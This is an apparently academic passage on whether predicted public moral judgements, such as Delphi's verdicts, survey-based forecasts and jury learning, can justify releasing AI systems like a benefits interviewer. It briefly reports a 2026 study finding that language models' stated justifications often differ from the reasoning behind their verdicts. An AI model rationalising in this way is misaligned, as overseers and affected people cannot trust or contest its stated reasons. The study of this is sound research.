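Talat, Blix and colleagues published a first version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), soon after Delphi appeared. Jiang and colleagues argued in a revision of their own paper that Delphi only describes what people think. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions around the world since 1981 without endorsing them. Concluding that people *should* follow the majority requires a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they don't offer.

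Delphi's answers are prescriptive. Its verdict on killing a bear is "It's wrong", not "most of our American annotators would call this wrong". The World Values Survey, by contrast, reports percentages by country, so readers can see whose opinion it is and how many people disagree. When GeekWire asked Delphi whether drug addicts should be jailed, it answered "They shouldn't", and when asked whether universal healthcare should be a basic human right, it answered "It should". Americans disagree about both questions, but Delphi's answers don't show that.

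Early publicity also encouraged people to treat Delphi's answers as moral verdicts. According to Allen and Karlan's article for the Carnegie Council, Delphi was at first billed as a "moral machine", and AI2 presented it in a newsletter as "a first step toward machine morality". By the time Nautilus wrote about it, however, each answer came with a notice that it was "automatically extrapolated from a survey of US crowd workers". That notice gives users much of the information they need to read the answers as descriptions of people's judgments. In a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, Karlan predicted that many people would attribute moral authority to Delphi anyway. He may be right, but this is a guess rather than a measurement.

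A notice has no effect when the reader is another program. Software acts directly on Delphi's verdicts in the game-playing and story-writing applications, and Jiang and colleagues also adapted Delphi to detect hate speech. They write that people, not algorithms, should decide whether and how to apply Delphi's moral sense in automated decisions. This makes whoever builds the application responsible, which is reasonable, but it also means that Delphi can no longer be defended as merely descriptive once an application uses its verdicts.

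Talat and colleagues object that people's judgements conflict, so a system of ethics built from them would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues reply that philosophers who seek reflective equilibrium also start from conflicting judgements, much as scientists start from conflicting measurements. Their reply is the stronger argument, so conflicting labels are no obstacle in principle. However, they admit that their model, Delphi, doesn't resolve conflicts through reflective equilibrium, and its verdicts can be inconsistent. For example, it rated practising drums at 12:15 pm as okay and at 12:30 pm as rude.

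### Forecasting resistance

Eriksson and colleagues can make a simpler reply, because their stated aim is "anticipating public resistance". A predicted mean of 4.06 on a seven-point scale, for American adults in 2025, is a claim about survey answers, which can be wrong but isn't an instruction about what to do. Talat and colleagues accept surveys as a proper way to describe moral views, so their objection to verdicts hardly applies to such predictions.

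Eriksson and colleagues also recommend the method for "guiding responsible innovation" and suggest that policymakers can use it to anticipate which applications "will require regulatory intervention". The ratings can show which uses people want regulated, but those may not be the uses that need it. An AI system that interviews benefits applicants and quietly marks down those with strong accents could be popular with everyone else and still need regulating.

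Advising developers to aim for designs that score well on the moral qualities has a similar weakness, because the scores measure perceptions. A company can lower its interviewer's dishonesty score, and so raise its predicted acceptability, either by telling applicants the truth about the interviewer or by hiding whatever would look dishonest.

### Who answers for a verdict?

Talat and colleagues argued in 2022 that language models lack the abilities needed to take part in moral debate. Delphi, for example, gives no reasons for its verdicts, but newer models readily do. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested how well nine newer models defend their verdicts on 200 general moral dilemmas with no agreed answer.

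For each response, a judge model identified the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences, and asked the critical questions that go with that type. The tested model replied, and two judge models graded whether its claims were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. All nine models scored well above the minimum. (The two judges were also among the nine models tested, though people reviewed the cases where the judges disagreed about a failure.)

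The test also compared each model's stated justification with the reasoning it had produced before the verdict. For every model whose reasoning was available, the two used different types of argument in at least 20% of the dilemmas. The models also defended the earlier reasoning better than the justification they presented to the reader. The official reason that an applicant refutes may therefore have played little part in the verdict. Human officials rationalise too, but they can lose their jobs for it, a deterrent that doesn't apply to models.

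In *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, Aijaz (2026) sets out five grounds on which outsiders could challenge a system that makes moral decisions: its ethical principles, the facts it relied on, the lack of explanation for its decisions, its results in practice, and the lack of any way for people to correct or override it. Aijaz concedes that such challenges usually come after release, when the system may already have made millions of decisions.

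A verdict on whether to release the benefits interviewer would be even harder to challenge, because applicants would probably never learn that it existed. Talat and colleagues point out that European data-protection law lets people contest some automated decisions that affect them. An applicant might use this right to contest the interviewer's decision in her own case, but the decision to release the product isn't about her in particular. The company could partly address this by having a named manager sign the release decision and publish the reasons for it, so that others could judge whether the model's prediction of approval was a good enough reason.

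### From "people will approve" to "it is acceptable"

A forecast that people will approve of an AI system does not establish that the system is ethically acceptable unless one also assumes that whatever people approve of is justified. Two cases show that this is a strong assumption.

In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing had a mean rating of 5.24 out of 7. Whether the shutdown is justified may depend on whether the AI really is conscious. If it isn't, the shutdown probably wrongs nobody, but if it is, the organisation may be doing something terrible. The respondents had no way to know which was true, so the rating is the same in both cases.

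Opinion on such questions also seems unsettled. In the same survey, treating an AI with human-like intelligence as property "to be bought, sold, or discarded at will" scored only 3.65. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 Sentience Institute survey in which 71% of Americans believed that sentient AIs deserve respectful treatment and 85% believed that AIs should remain subservient to humans. If the AI treated as property has interests, it has the most at stake but had no say in the first survey.

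The other case is the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast during the Second World War. In the spring of 1942, the National Opinion Research Center asked Americans whether "we are doing the right thing" in moving Japanese non-citizens away from the Pacific coast (the wording is recorded in *Preliminary Results of Nation-Wide Survey of Public Opinion on Japanese Evacuation*). According to YouGov, 93% said it was right and 1% said it was wrong. A smaller majority, 59% to 25%, supported moving American citizens of Japanese ancestry. That December, Gallup found that 48% of Americans would not let the detainees return to the coast after the war, while 35% would.

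Opinion later turned against the internment. American Community Media's *Majority of Americans Say Japanese Internment Was 'Shameful'* reports a survey of 1,116 adult citizens in which 66% called it unjust or shameful. A predictor fitted to American opinion in early 1942 could have forecast the 93% exactly and shown no error on a held-out test, but its output would have been disastrous as moral guidance.

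The policy was wrong because the government locked people up for their ancestry, without evidence against them as individuals. That argument was available in 1942, and its strength didn't depend on how many people accepted it. So neither the earlier survey nor the later one proves whether the policy was right.

### What approval is worth

Public approval still matters. A benefits agency spends public money and has power over people who can't take their claim elsewhere, so the public has a right to a say in how it works. An ethics expert also needs some authority to overrule public opinion. Jiang and colleagues similarly say of their own profession that scientists alone shouldn't choose the moral principles that AI systems follow.

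This is a good argument for consulting people, but a weaker one for predicting what they would say. Countries with accurate opinion polls still hold elections, because voting gives people power over the result that a forecast doesn't. A consultation also lets people hear objections and change their minds. Henselmans and colleagues explain that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished reasoning by oneself about what is justified from justifying a norm to the people it affects, who can then contest it. Some researchers propose that an AI system should anticipate those people's counterarguments, but Henselmans and colleagues report that current simulations still fall short on deliberation and representation, and Habermas wanted the conversation to actually take place. Even a real vote has limits, since a majority in 1942 had no right to imprison a minority.

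Approval might also be evidence of what is right. Jiang and colleagues mention, without endorsing it, the view that averaging many moral judgements could approach an objective truth, just as averaging many guesses gives a good estimate of the number of marbles in a jar. Suppose there is a correct rating, t. Person j's judgement is then

y_j = t + b + e_j

where b is an error that everyone shares and e_j is that person's own error. Averaging removes only the personal errors. If these are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the random error in the average is 0.2 points for 100 people and 0.02 for 10,000. If everyone shares a prejudice worth 3 points, the average is still about 3 points off, however many people answer.

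Opening the jar of marbles shows how large b is, but for moral judgements people have to argue about it. Agreement is more trustworthy when the people who agree know the facts, have nothing to gain and include those who would bear the consequences. These conditions often hold well enough for everyday matters such as breaking a promise to a friend, but they are more doubtful for a system that decides poor people's claims. Poor people are among the groups for which Delphi made the most frequent errors on human rights.

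### Uses that survive the critique

These objections don't rule out predicting people's moral judgments, as long as the predictions are presented as predictions. "We expect American adults to rate this interviewer about 4 out of 7" specifies a population and a scale, so a survey can prove it wrong. Social scientists can also use a model to study moral opinion, provided they check it against ordinary surveys. Talat and colleagues themselves prefer models that assist people, and a predictor that flags a design for discussion could fit that preference.

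The company should treat a low forecast as a reason to look for a moral fault and to ask applicants what they object to, but it shouldn't stop looking just because a forecast is high. The public may not have noticed a fault, or may not be the people who suffer from it.

A predictor shouldn't approve or block a release by itself, and a company shouldn't quote its score to regulators as proof that a product is ethical. Nor should a company keep rewriting a product's description until the score improves. Rewriting the description of an AI job interviewer, for example, doesn't change the interviews that applicants go through.

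Automatic filters for hate speech are a harder case. A website with millions of posts can't have a person judge each one, so some norm has to be built into the software. The critique then applies to how the website does this. The website could publish the rule the filter is meant to apply, name the people responsible for it, and let users appeal to a person who can overturn the result. A model trained on crowdworkers' judgements might still sort the posts, but users could dispute the rule with a person.

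## Predicting the spread of judgements instead of one verdict

Neither Delphi's verdicts nor a predicted mean shows how many people would disagree. Some researchers, called perspectivists, hold that disagreement between annotators is information about people, and that a model should predict how different people would judge a case. Such a model might predict that 60% of American adults would approve of the benefits interviewer but that most people who have claimed benefits would not.

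### Why annotators disagree

If ten annotators read a one-line description of the interviewer, six might call it acceptable and four unacceptable. The four may have answered that way for different reasons. One may have clicked at random, another may have misread what the product does, a third might have called it acceptable the day before, and the fourth may believe that no machine should decide whether a person can pay the rent.

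Careless answers are common enough to matter. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,410 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and 183 failed at least one attention check. Researchers can exclude these people, but someone who passes the checks may still rush through the other questions.

An ambiguous description can split even people with identical values, because they imagine different products. A clearer one should remove this kind of disagreement.

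People also change their minds. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about similar kidney decisions. Four changed an opinion during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. One participant first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later treated them as a sign of quality of life. A model trained on his first answer would have learned a view he dropped during the same interview.

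The larger kidney study, by Keswani and colleagues, measured how often this happens among 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which repeated kidney choices on ten occasions, had also found that people's answers were unstable.

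This instability could account for a good part of a six-to-four split, but not all of it. Two people drawn at random from a population that divides 60 to 40 will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If a person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of that person's own answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If they depart from it 6% of the time, their answers will differ 11% of the time. A company can find out how much of a split comes from instability by asking some annotators the same question again a week later.

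Some of the remaining disagreement reflects real differences of value. Some of the 20 interviewees wanted to favour patients with children, because other lives depend on them, while others thought this unfair to people without children. In one comparison that all 20 judged, 12 chose patient A, who had a dependent and would gain ten years of life, over patient B, who had none and would gain twenty. One participant chose B for the extra years, while another chose A because ten more years would mean leaving behind a young adult rather than a child. They had read the same facts, so a clearer description wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

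### Predictable averages

Average ratings can be predictable even when individuals disagree. In the survey of 100 AI items, Eriksson and colleagues found that systematic differences between items accounted for only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings. The other 63.3% came from differences in people's general leniency, their disagreements about particular items, and momentary noise. Yet five moral qualities predicted the mean ratings very accurately.

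Both results are possible because averaging removes most of the variation between raters. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings from r, the reliability of a single rating:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 589 participants rating 12 of the 100 items each, k is about 70.7. A single rating has a reliability of 0.367, so

r_k = (70.7 × 0.367) / (1 + 69.7 × 0.367) ≈ 25.9 / 26.6 ≈ 0.98

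Means from a second panel of the same size and population should therefore correlate at about 0.98 with the first panel's. With ten raters per item, the correlation would be 0.85.

The formula assumes that all ratings are equally reliable and that raters' deviations from the mean are independent. These assumptions hold only roughly here, because a lenient participant raises the means of 12 items at once. A misunderstanding everyone shares doesn't lower the reliability, since a second panel would repeat it.

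A reliable mean can also hide a divided public. An average of 4 on the seven-point scale could come from 70 people who all feel neutral, or from 35 who answer 1 and 35 who answer 7. The company would face indifference in the first case and organised opposition in the second.

### Where people disagree about AI

The survey by Mun and colleagues directly examined disagreement about uses of AI. Of its 197 participants, 100 judged the eligibility interviewer and the other job-replacing AIs, and 97 judged five personal health tools, ranging from medical advice to suggestions for healthier ingredients. Participants said whether each AI should be developed and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5. Multiplying the answer (1 or −1) by the confidence rating gives a score from −5 to 5, and the standard deviation of these scores measures disagreement.

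| Use of AI | In favour of development | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketer | 63% | 4.08 |
| Lawyer | 52% | 4.00 |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 3.99 |
| Eligibility interviewer | 58% | 3.96 |
| Digital medical advice | 67% | 3.80 |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 3.08 |
| Nutrition optimiser | 93% | 2.16 |

The four most divisive uses all replace a worker. IT support does too, but most people were happy with it. Yes-or-no answers vary most when opinion is evenly split, so the last column largely shows which uses lack a clear majority. All the personal uses also concern health, so the study doesn't show whether people are more divided about AI at work in general or just agree more about health uses such as recipes.

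Some of the disagreement is related to gender, employment and AI literacy. In a regression that controlled for other characteristics, participants who were not men were about 24 percentage points less likely than men to favour developing the job-replacing AIs. Across all ten uses, people who worked at least 40 hours a week were about 12 points more favourable than people without a job. Frequent users of generative AI were more accepting, while people who knew more about AI ethics were less so. The gender difference is statistically strong, but some of the weaker associations may be due to chance because the study tested many characteristics with fewer than 200 participants.

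People also gave different kinds of reasons. For IT support, 91% of the explanations weighed costs and benefits. For the teacher, 30% appealed to a rule, such as the need for a human touch. People who gave rule-based reasons were less favourable to development and more confident in their answers. It would be more useful to predict why people object as well as how many do, since a better product probably won't win over those who object on principle.

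### Four ways to learn from a split vote

A model's builders have to decide what to do with ten labels that disagree. Suppose three of the ten annotators have claimed benefits, and all three object to the interviewer, as does one of the other seven.

| Method | What the model learns from | Ideal output for the interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label, "acceptable" | Acceptable |
| Full distribution | The share who accept it, 0.6 | 60% acceptable, 40% unacceptable |
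| One output per annotator | Ten labels, each with an annotator's identity | Six named acceptances and four named objections |
| Named jury of three claimants and two others | The same ten labels, plus facts about each annotator | Unacceptable, usually by three votes to two |

With *majority vote*, training pushes the model's probability for "acceptable" towards 1 and discards the four objections. Majority labels can also contradict one another. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out that two sentences with the same offensive phrase can receive opposite labels because different people happened to judge them. The model is then trained on labels that look inconsistent, even if every annotator was consistent.

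Training on the full distribution of answers keeps the proportions. Researchers often score a forecast by its Manhattan distance from the real distribution, which is the sum of the errors for each answer. A forecast of 70% acceptable scores |0.7 − 0.6| + |0.3 − 0.4| = 0.2, while the majority-vote model, which is certain the answer is "acceptable", scores 0.8. The forecast still doesn't show who the four objectors are, or that three of them are the people the product is for.

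A model with *one output per annotator* has a large shared part, which processes the text, and a small part for each person. In the simplest version, the shared part computes a score for each possible answer, and a fixed adjustment for each annotator raises or lowers that score. If the shared part gives "acceptable" a 60% chance, the log-odds are log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. An adjustment of −1 for a strict annotator lowers the log-odds to −0.6, a 35% chance, while an adjustment of +1 for a lenient one raises them to 1.4, an 80% chance. More elaborate versions can represent a person who is strict about privacy and lenient about job losses.

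Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested this approach on 27,665 social-media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. A model trained on majority labels scored 57.3. A model that predicted each of the 18 annotators' labels and then took the majority vote scored 59.5, so preserving the disagreement in training gave slightly better results even when the output was a single verdict.

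The variance of the individual predictions also helped identify doubtful verdicts. A six-to-four vote has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. In the hate-speech test, the predicted votes had an average variance of 0.05 when the model got the majority right and 0.17 when it got it wrong. A company could ask real people when the predicted variance is high.

### Choosing a jury

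*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) adds a step in which the user chooses the makeup of a jury. The system predicts how every annotator would judge an item, draws 100 juries with that makeup, averages the predicted votes in each and reports the median result. In the benefits example, a jury of three claimants and two others would always reject the interviewer. If the predictions are right, about 71% of these juries would split three to two, and the rest four to one.

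The researchers tried this on toxic online comments, and 18 moderators of online communities chose the make-up of the juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of people who aren't white was 2.9 times that among the original annotators, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. These juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on an average of 13.6% of comments. The differences were concentrated on comments that the original annotators had disagreed about.

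The 13.6% shows that the choice of judges affects the outcome, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Gordon and colleagues admit that a user could leave out a relevant group or fill the jury with racists. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that the people affected can object to it. Annotators' votes also determine a conventional classifier's verdicts, but the public rarely learns who the annotators were.

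### Recent tests

General language models have trouble predicting disagreement. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with about 32 judgements of each. They asked ten language models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. The best GPT models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of several models differed by 22.

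The models did well when nearly all the commenters agreed. When the commenters were almost evenly split, the GPT models' error rose to about 34 points, because they kept giving the same answer, usually "acceptable". A program that always forecasts 50% would have been off by at most ten points on dilemmas with 40% to 60% approval.

However, asking a model for its own verdict many times is a poor way to estimate the spread of human judgements, because the variation in its answers reflects its uncertainty about what to say rather than disagreement among people. Strimling and colleagues got good results by asking directly for an average, and asking directly what share of people approve might also work better than repeated sampling. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

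*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent comparison of methods, a competition called Learning With Disagreements. Fifteen teams predicted either the full distribution of labels or each annotator's own label for irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference. None of these is a moral judgement, but people disagree about them for some of the same reasons.

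On the irony data, which had 506 annotators and nine languages, the winning team did only slightly better than simple baselines. Its forecasts of the distribution of labels were off by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave every item the same forecast. Its predictions of individual labels were wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. The systems did much better on two datasets where the same four people had labelled every item and explained their labels in writing, but a company usually knows far less than that about the public.

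The three best teams overall first predicted each individual's judgement, then added these up to get the distribution. This suggests that modelling individuals is useful even if the company only wants percentages.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) found larger gains in a study of moral language. It used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral values such as fairness and loyalty. The annotators marked which values a tweet expressed, not whether anyone had acted wrongly. A standard model scored 62.6 on the annotators' individual labels. Adding a fixed adjustment for each annotator raised the score to 66.8, and giving each annotator a full set of weights raised it to 72.8.

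Part of this improvement may have little to do with moral outlook. When the researchers replaced the learned adjustments with a record of how often each annotator used each label, the simpler model did about equally well. The learned adjustments may mostly reflect how readily each annotator sees a moral theme in a tweet. The version with full sets of weights was also noticeably worse at predicting the combined label, because it had to predict how people would judge kinds of tweet they had never seen.

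Researchers who still use a majority label have become more careful about it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) treats it as a practical point of comparison rather than moral truth, and compares the reasons behind the answers as well. It excludes items without a majority from the score. This is sensible for measuring agreement with a majority, but it removes some of the cases where a developer most needs to know what people think.

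### Small groups and stereotypes

Models of individual annotators need many labels from each person. In the hate-speech data, the average annotator had judged about 4,800 posts. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, each participant rated 12 items, far too few to learn how that person weighs accountability against benefit. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues turned to emotion labels, some of the 82 annotators had never given a positive label for the emotion in question, so the model had no positive examples from them to learn from. Predicting each annotator's labels beat the standard method on two of six emotions, and on four after they removed everyone with fewer than about a thousand labels.

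Removing people with few labels may remove the people the company cares about most. In the study by Mun and colleagues, seven unemployed job-seekers judged the eligibility interviewer, and an approval rate estimated from seven people can have a standard error of 19 percentage points. A model can make the estimate more stable by using data from everyone else, but the estimate then partly reflects their judgements too.

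Pooling people by gender, age or ethnicity provides more labels, but it risks stereotyping individuals. If men are half the population, and 71% of men and 47% of everyone else favour an AI that replaces a worker (a gap of the size that Mun and colleagues found), then guessing "yes" for everybody is wrong 41% of the time. Guessing "yes" for men and "no" for the rest is still wrong 38% of the time. Knowing a person's gender therefore barely helps the company predict that person's answer, even though the two groups' averages differ by 24 percentage points.

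In most of these experiments, demographic information helped little or not at all. Russo and colleagues told language models to imitate a person of a given age and gender, and the results were slightly worse than those of GPT models without such instructions. The winners of the 2025 competition gained a lot from examples of an annotator's earlier labels and almost nothing from demographic facts, although another team found nationality and ethnicity helpful. Gordon and colleagues model individuals partly because demographics are a limited guide, and their display shows how much the members of a group differ. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping annotators by how much they agree, which pools labels without assuming that people of the same age or gender think alike.

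Nobody yet knows how well these methods predict the judgements of people who supplied no labels. Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in its training data, which Leonardelli and colleagues name as a limitation. The company wants to predict the judgements of the public, nearly all of whom will have supplied no labels.

### One decision from many judgements

The company can release different versions of the AI interviewer, or let applicants choose between the AI and a caseworker, but it eventually has to turn the spread of predicted judgements into one decision.

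The voting rule can change the result. Suppose the ten annotators rank three designs:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | AI decides | Caseworker decides after an AI interview | No AI |
| 3 | Caseworker decides after an AI interview | No AI | AI decides |
| 3 | No AI | Caseworker decides after an AI interview | AI decides |

If only first choices count, the fully automated design wins, although six of the ten like it least. In head-to-head votes, the design with a caseworker beats the automated one by six to four and the one without AI by seven to three. It also wins a Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, with 13 points against 9 for the design without AI and 8 for the automated one. A yes-or-no forecast for the automated design would not have revealed this compromise.

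Computer scientists have built systems that vote in this way. Gordon and colleagues describe a project called WeBuildAI, in which each person affected by a decision designs a model of their own beliefs, and each model then casts one vote. Other systems combine the models instead of their votes. Keswani and colleagues report that Noothigattu and colleagues used answers from the Moral Machine, the experiment about self-driving cars, to train models that simulate both individual and group judgements.

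One way to turn individual models into a group model is to average their weights, which is kinder to minorities than a vote but not fully proportional. Imagine that 70% of people judge designs only by waiting time and 30% only by the risk of a wrongful refusal. In a majority vote, the minority loses every dispute. Averaging gives waiting time a weight of 0.7 and wrongful refusals a weight of 0.3. If designs differ from one another in all directions equally, the minority wins a dispute when the two designs differ enough on wrongful refusals, and this happens in

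arctan(0.3 / 0.7) / 90° ≈ 26%

of disputes, a little less than its 30% share. The minority does worse as the two groups' values move further apart. If their weights point 150 degrees apart instead of 90, it wins only about 13%. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. In the original case, a minority that reports weights three times as strong as its real ones would win 58% of disputes, until the majority did the same.

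Critics of majority rule call its worst outcomes the tyranny of the majority. The danger is greatest when the people who approve aren't the ones who would be harmed. Six annotators who will never claim benefits may like the interviewer because it saves tax money, while a wrong decision could cost a claimant a month's income. Counting votes gives both interests the same weight. Gordon and colleagues note that governments often protect minorities with further institutions, such as a second chamber of parliament. The company could similarly require predicted majorities among both claimants and the general public, and the interviewer would then fail.

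That rule has drawbacks too. Three claimants could block a product that would have shortened the wait for thousands of others, and the prediction is least reliable for small groups.

The company should choose its rule for selecting jurors before seeing the predictions. A jury that mirrors the ten annotators approves the interviewer, while one with a majority of claimants rejects it. Otherwise, a manager who wants to launch on schedule could keep changing the jury's makeup until it approves.

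## Where the labelled moral judgements come from, and their faults

Researchers have gathered more than a million labels about everyday human conduct but very few about uses of AI. Most of the labels used to build Delphi came originally from 137 paid workers, nearly all of whom had lived in the United States for at least ten years.

### The sources of Delphi's labels

Jiang and colleagues built the Norm Bank, Delphi's 1.7 million training examples, from four existing datasets: Social Chemistry, Moral Stories, Social Bias Frames and ETHICS. The judgements in all four come from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, compiled what the original papers report about these workers:

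| Dataset | Examples in the Norm Bank | Share | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | 89% | 89% white, 66% under 40, 80% with some college education |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 9% | 77% white, 56% under 40, 89% with some college education |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | 2% | 82% white, average age 36 |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | 1% | Not reported |

A fifth dataset, *Scruples* (2020), trained only the feature for comparing two statements, which AI2 removed.

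*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) matters mainly because of its size. It contains 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 one-sentence situations. Of these situations, 32,000 came from a Reddit forum for confessions, 30,000 from another Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, 30,000 from a collection of very short stories and 12,000 from the advice column *Dear Abby*. For each situation, such as wanting to uninvite a friend from a wedding, workers wrote one to five rules, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old.

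Reddit therefore supplied about 60% of the situations. If each situation produced the same number of training examples, about 58% of the Norm Bank would come from Reddit posts through Social Chemistry and Moral Stories alone. Reddit users mostly determined the topics, and the paid workers supplied the verdicts. People use these forums to discuss personal matters such as quarrels about weddings and roommates, not institutional decisions such as whether a benefits agency should automate its interviews.

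Each crowdsourced label also starts from one worker's judgement, not a vote. One worker wrote each rule, and usually a different worker split it into an action and a judgement. The second worker had to record what the writer meant, even if they disagreed with it. They could note their disagreement in a separate field by estimating how many people would share the judgement. For example, the instructions give "It's okay to have an abortion" as a rule that about half of people would accept. Delphi takes its label only from the judgement field, so the label leaves out this estimate.

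In the yes/no part of the Norm Bank, the workers' rules count as statements that society generally accepts, and the reversed versions count as statements that it rejects. This method records one worker's opinion as society's, as with the Social Chemistry rule "You shouldn't smoke weed."

Delphi may also have learned a shortcut from this method. When Fraser and colleagues gave it statements from a standard moral questionnaire, it agreed with all of them and rejected almost all their direct negations. A model could learn this pattern from a training set in which the original sentence is always right and the reversed one always wrong.

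Only 400 of the rules have labels from 50 people each. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses this subset, which draws equally on the four sources and has 100 annotators in total.

### How one bad rule becomes seventeen examples

Moral Stories takes its rules from Social Chemistry, so it is not an independent second source. For each story, its writers took one rule and invented a situation with one action that follows the rule and one that breaks it. The first action counts as moral and the second as immoral, so whether the labels are right depends on whether the rule is a good one.

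Forbes and colleagues give "It's good to take medicine your doctor prescribes" as an example of a rule that is advice rather than morality. Suppose a worker used this rule to write a story in which a patient stops taking her pills because they make her ill. The dataset would label her action immoral, even if neither the worker who wrote the rule nor the one who wrote the story thought it was.

The error is also repeated across many training examples. Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules became 1.5 million examples in the Norm Bank, about five per rule. The roughly 12,000 stories became 144,000 examples, or twelve per story, because Jiang and colleagues presented the same actions with different amounts of context and also as questions. A bad rule that a story writer picked up would therefore appear in about 17 training examples, five from the rule and twelve from the story. A held-out test from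 the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that repeats the mistake would be scored as correct.

A 2026 paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, still uses both the Norm Bank and ETHICS, and acknowledges the Norm Bank's "demographic imprint". The two datasets aren't fully independent tests, because the Norm Bank contains part of ETHICS.

### Labels about AI

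The Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, has collected millions of judgements about an AI system's own conduct. That is enough to estimate the average effect of each of its nine factors very precisely, at least for the kind of person who visits such a website. But all the judgements are about whom a car should hit, so a model trained on them learns how much weight people give to youth, not whether they want self-driving cars on their street.

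The surveys on uses of AI by Mun and colleagues (10 items), Brauner and colleagues (71) and Eriksson and colleagues (100) can't simply be pooled into one training set. They use different questions and scales, one was conducted in Germany, and 20 of the items in Eriksson and colleagues' survey describe how people treat an AI. Friis and Riley's survey covers 940 occupations with about 25 ratings each, but every question is about automating a job, so it contains little about how a system's design affects approval.

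A hundred items are enough for a regression with five weights. A text model has to work out for itself which parts of a description matter, and a list of 100 uses may mention a right of appeal once or not at all. Testing is difficult too. If a developer trains on 80 items, holds out 20 and gets 16 of them right, the accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 9 percentage points

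The true accuracy could easily be 65% or 95%.

Judgements of everyday conduct are a reasonable substitute for judgements of AI when people object to an AI for the same reason they would object to a person, as with lying. But in the regression by Eriksson and colleagues, unnaturalness lowers the predicted rating of AI that determines eligibility for benefits by 0.52 points (2.62 × 0.20), and reduced accountability lowers it by 0.59 points (0.99 × 0.60). Stories about weddings and roommates seldom involve either, so a model trained only on such stories could miss roughly 1.1 points of disapproval on a seven-point scale.

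### Advice, easy cases and imagined products

Some labels in the Norm Bank aren't about morality. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, and answers "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee while pregnant and to drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first two answers are medical advice and the third is a religious rule, but all three look like moral judgements. Social Chemistry's workers had marked which rules were advice. Forbes and colleagues suggested that later users might filter the rules by category, but kept all of them in their own experiments.

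Jiang and colleagues defend a broad collection because many psychologists see no clear line between morality and social convention. That is a good reason to include judgements about table manners, but not judgements about allergies. A predictor with this fault might give a low score to an AI that recommends extreme diets, and the developer couldn't tell whether people would find the product immoral or merely unwise.

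Other labels cover only easy cases. ETHICS contains scenarios chosen to be clear-cut, which makes its labels more reliable but leaves out the cases that are hard to predict. In early results reported by Fraser and colleagues, Delphi classified 80.4% of test items correctly as good, discretionary or bad, and 94.5% when "good" and "discretionary" counted as one class, so about seven in ten of its errors were confusions between those two. The company with the benefits interviewer needs to tell them apart, because applicants may tolerate a product that they don't welcome.

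Annotators often judge AI products they have never used. Brauner and colleagues asked people about things AI might do in ten years, and the Moral Machine asks visitors about hypothetical fatal car crashes. People can judge a situation differently when they experience it than when they imagine it. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than when they read about them. Reactions to a description are the right data for forecasting the first week of headlines, but they may be a poor guide to what job applicants will think after a year of AI interviews.

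### Missing context and ambiguous sentences

Many items in the Norm Bank don't say who is acting or where. Talat and colleagues quote "stealing money if you are bored", in which "you" could be anyone. The missing details hardly matter for judging theft, but they matter a great deal for "recording a conversation", which could be done by a jealous husband or a court clerk. Each annotator imagines the missing details, and the dataset records the verdict but not the situation they imagined.

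*NormBank* (2023), a different dataset from Delphi's despite the similar name, attaches conditions to each judgement, such as a person's role. It also labels behaviour as expected, okay or unexpected, rather than right or wrong. The same design would suit judgements about AI uses, with conditions such as who makes the final decision and whether applicants can appeal.

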